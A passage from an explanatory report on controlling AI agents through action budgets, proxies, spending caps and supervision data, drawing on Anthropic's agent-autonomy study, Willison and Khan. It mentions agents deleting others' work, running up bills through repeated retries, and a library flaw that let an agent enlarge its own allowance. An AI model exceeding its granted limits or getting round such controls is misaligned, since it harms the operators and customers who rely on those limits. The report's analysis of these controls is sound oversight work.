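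Malhotra estimates that a written instruction of this kind works about 80% of the time. That is enough to reduce redundant investigations, but it would be a poor defence against deleting other people's work. The hard limits are therefore in a proxy, a program that every request from the agent has to pass through. The proxy also labels each request with the agent's identity, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity, so an agent can't get a new allowance by changing its name.

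The design avoids much of the difficulty of setting weights because the team counts each kind of action separately and doesn't have to decide how many skipped tests equal one deleted job. But it therefore has no single figure for the harm an agent could do across all its actions. Malhotra gives no numbers for how often the limits stop legitimate work or what losses have occurred since, so the case for the design depends mostly on the reasoning behind it.

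Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* also has the company's security reviewers ask what untrusted content an agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread. It says the risk specific to agents is close to zero if the agent reads nothing an attacker could have written, and it advises moving quickly in that case. The cleanup agent is a counterexample because it did its damage with no attacker involved.

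### What do agents do in service?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest published sample of agents' actions, with 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the traffic of customers who build on Anthropic's models. Claude rated each call's risk from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

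| Group of calls | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary software features | 6.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 |
| Checking that a system is running | 1.1 |

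Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none.

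Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many runs. If these calls were spread at random, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service. The researchers saw each call in isolation and couldn't reliably join calls into runs, so they couldn't check for clustering or measure how often a budget would have stopped an agent.

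Using these scores as weights would be a mistake. Anthropic treats them as a way of comparing actions, and gave Claude no fixed criteria for each level. With a budget of 20, the averages would allow nine cryptocurrency trades of any size but only four retrievals of medical records. The scores do cast doubt on giving reading a weight of zero, as most of the published schemes do, because Claude rated retrieving medical records as riskier than changing a live application.

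The study also tracked how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch and step in rather than check every action. Most uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than a minute, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who leaves an agent alone that long depends on whatever limits are in place.

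On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of the times it stopped itself, it was seeking approval or confirmation. Ramp's agents never requested more budget, but they had no person to ask. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so training may also get agents to ask about budgets.

### Hard caps on spending

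Operators have more practice with limits on money. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that online services should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless they opt out. A warning email doesn't help if an agent spends thousands of dollars overnight, before the customer reads it.

Two of the largest cloud providers introduced such caps in 2026. Google Cloud launched one in July that limits monthly spending on specific services within a project. In September, Amazon Web Services introduced a monthly limit that pauses the whole project, though at first only for a limited number of customers. Model providers also offer limits, but some, such as OpenAI's maximum reply length, apply only to a single call.

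*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets, across 21 software frameworks for building agents. In a typical case, an agent retries a failing step for a few cents at a time until the bill reaches thousands of dollars. Khan found the cases in public bug reports, so they show that overruns happen in many independent projects but not how often. The catalogue covers only overspending, not other harms such as deleted data or leaked records.

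Even a simple spending cap is easy to implement badly. Khan tested a budget shared by several sub-agents. They overspent in all 30 runs when the counter let them check the balance at the same time, but never when it made them take turns. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for coordinating agents, had more basic faults in an early version. It ignored a dollar budget that had run out, and it accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving a sub-agent a negative budget. The developers fixed both faults in the next version.

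A cap also has to allow for costs unknown in advance. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost of calls, which kept spending under the cap but tied up money the agent could have used. This guarantee failed for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on a reply's length doesn't cover.

A spending cap doesn't prevent harm from actions that cost little money, such as the PocketOS deletion. It can also cause harm, because pausing a project when it reaches the cap cuts off the customers who depend on it. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000, but a hospital might rather pay the bill than lose its booking system.

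### What operators haven't published

Operators have published very little that would show whether cost weights work in service.

| Missing record | What it would show | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Whether operators agree about which actions are dangerous | Example tables in research papers |
| Refusals, and how many people overturned | Whether budgets mostly stop harm or legitimate work | Cursor's block rate of about 4%, from a classifier that keeps no budget |
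| Losses from actions that a budget allowed | Which weights are too low | Khan's catalogue of overspending |

Companies have reasons to keep these records private. A table of weights could help an attacker plan a campaign that stays under the limit, and a list of losses could invite lawsuits. Both reasons are weak for refusals, which a company could report as monthly totals for each kind of action.

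One company may have too few records to show how often deletions cause serious losses. If an agent has made 1,000 deletions without a serious loss, the true rate could still be as high as one in 333, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 deletions without a serious loss. Few companies will have that many, so setting reliable cost weights for rare disasters would probably require insurers or regulators to pool records from many operators, including which deletions had a backup.
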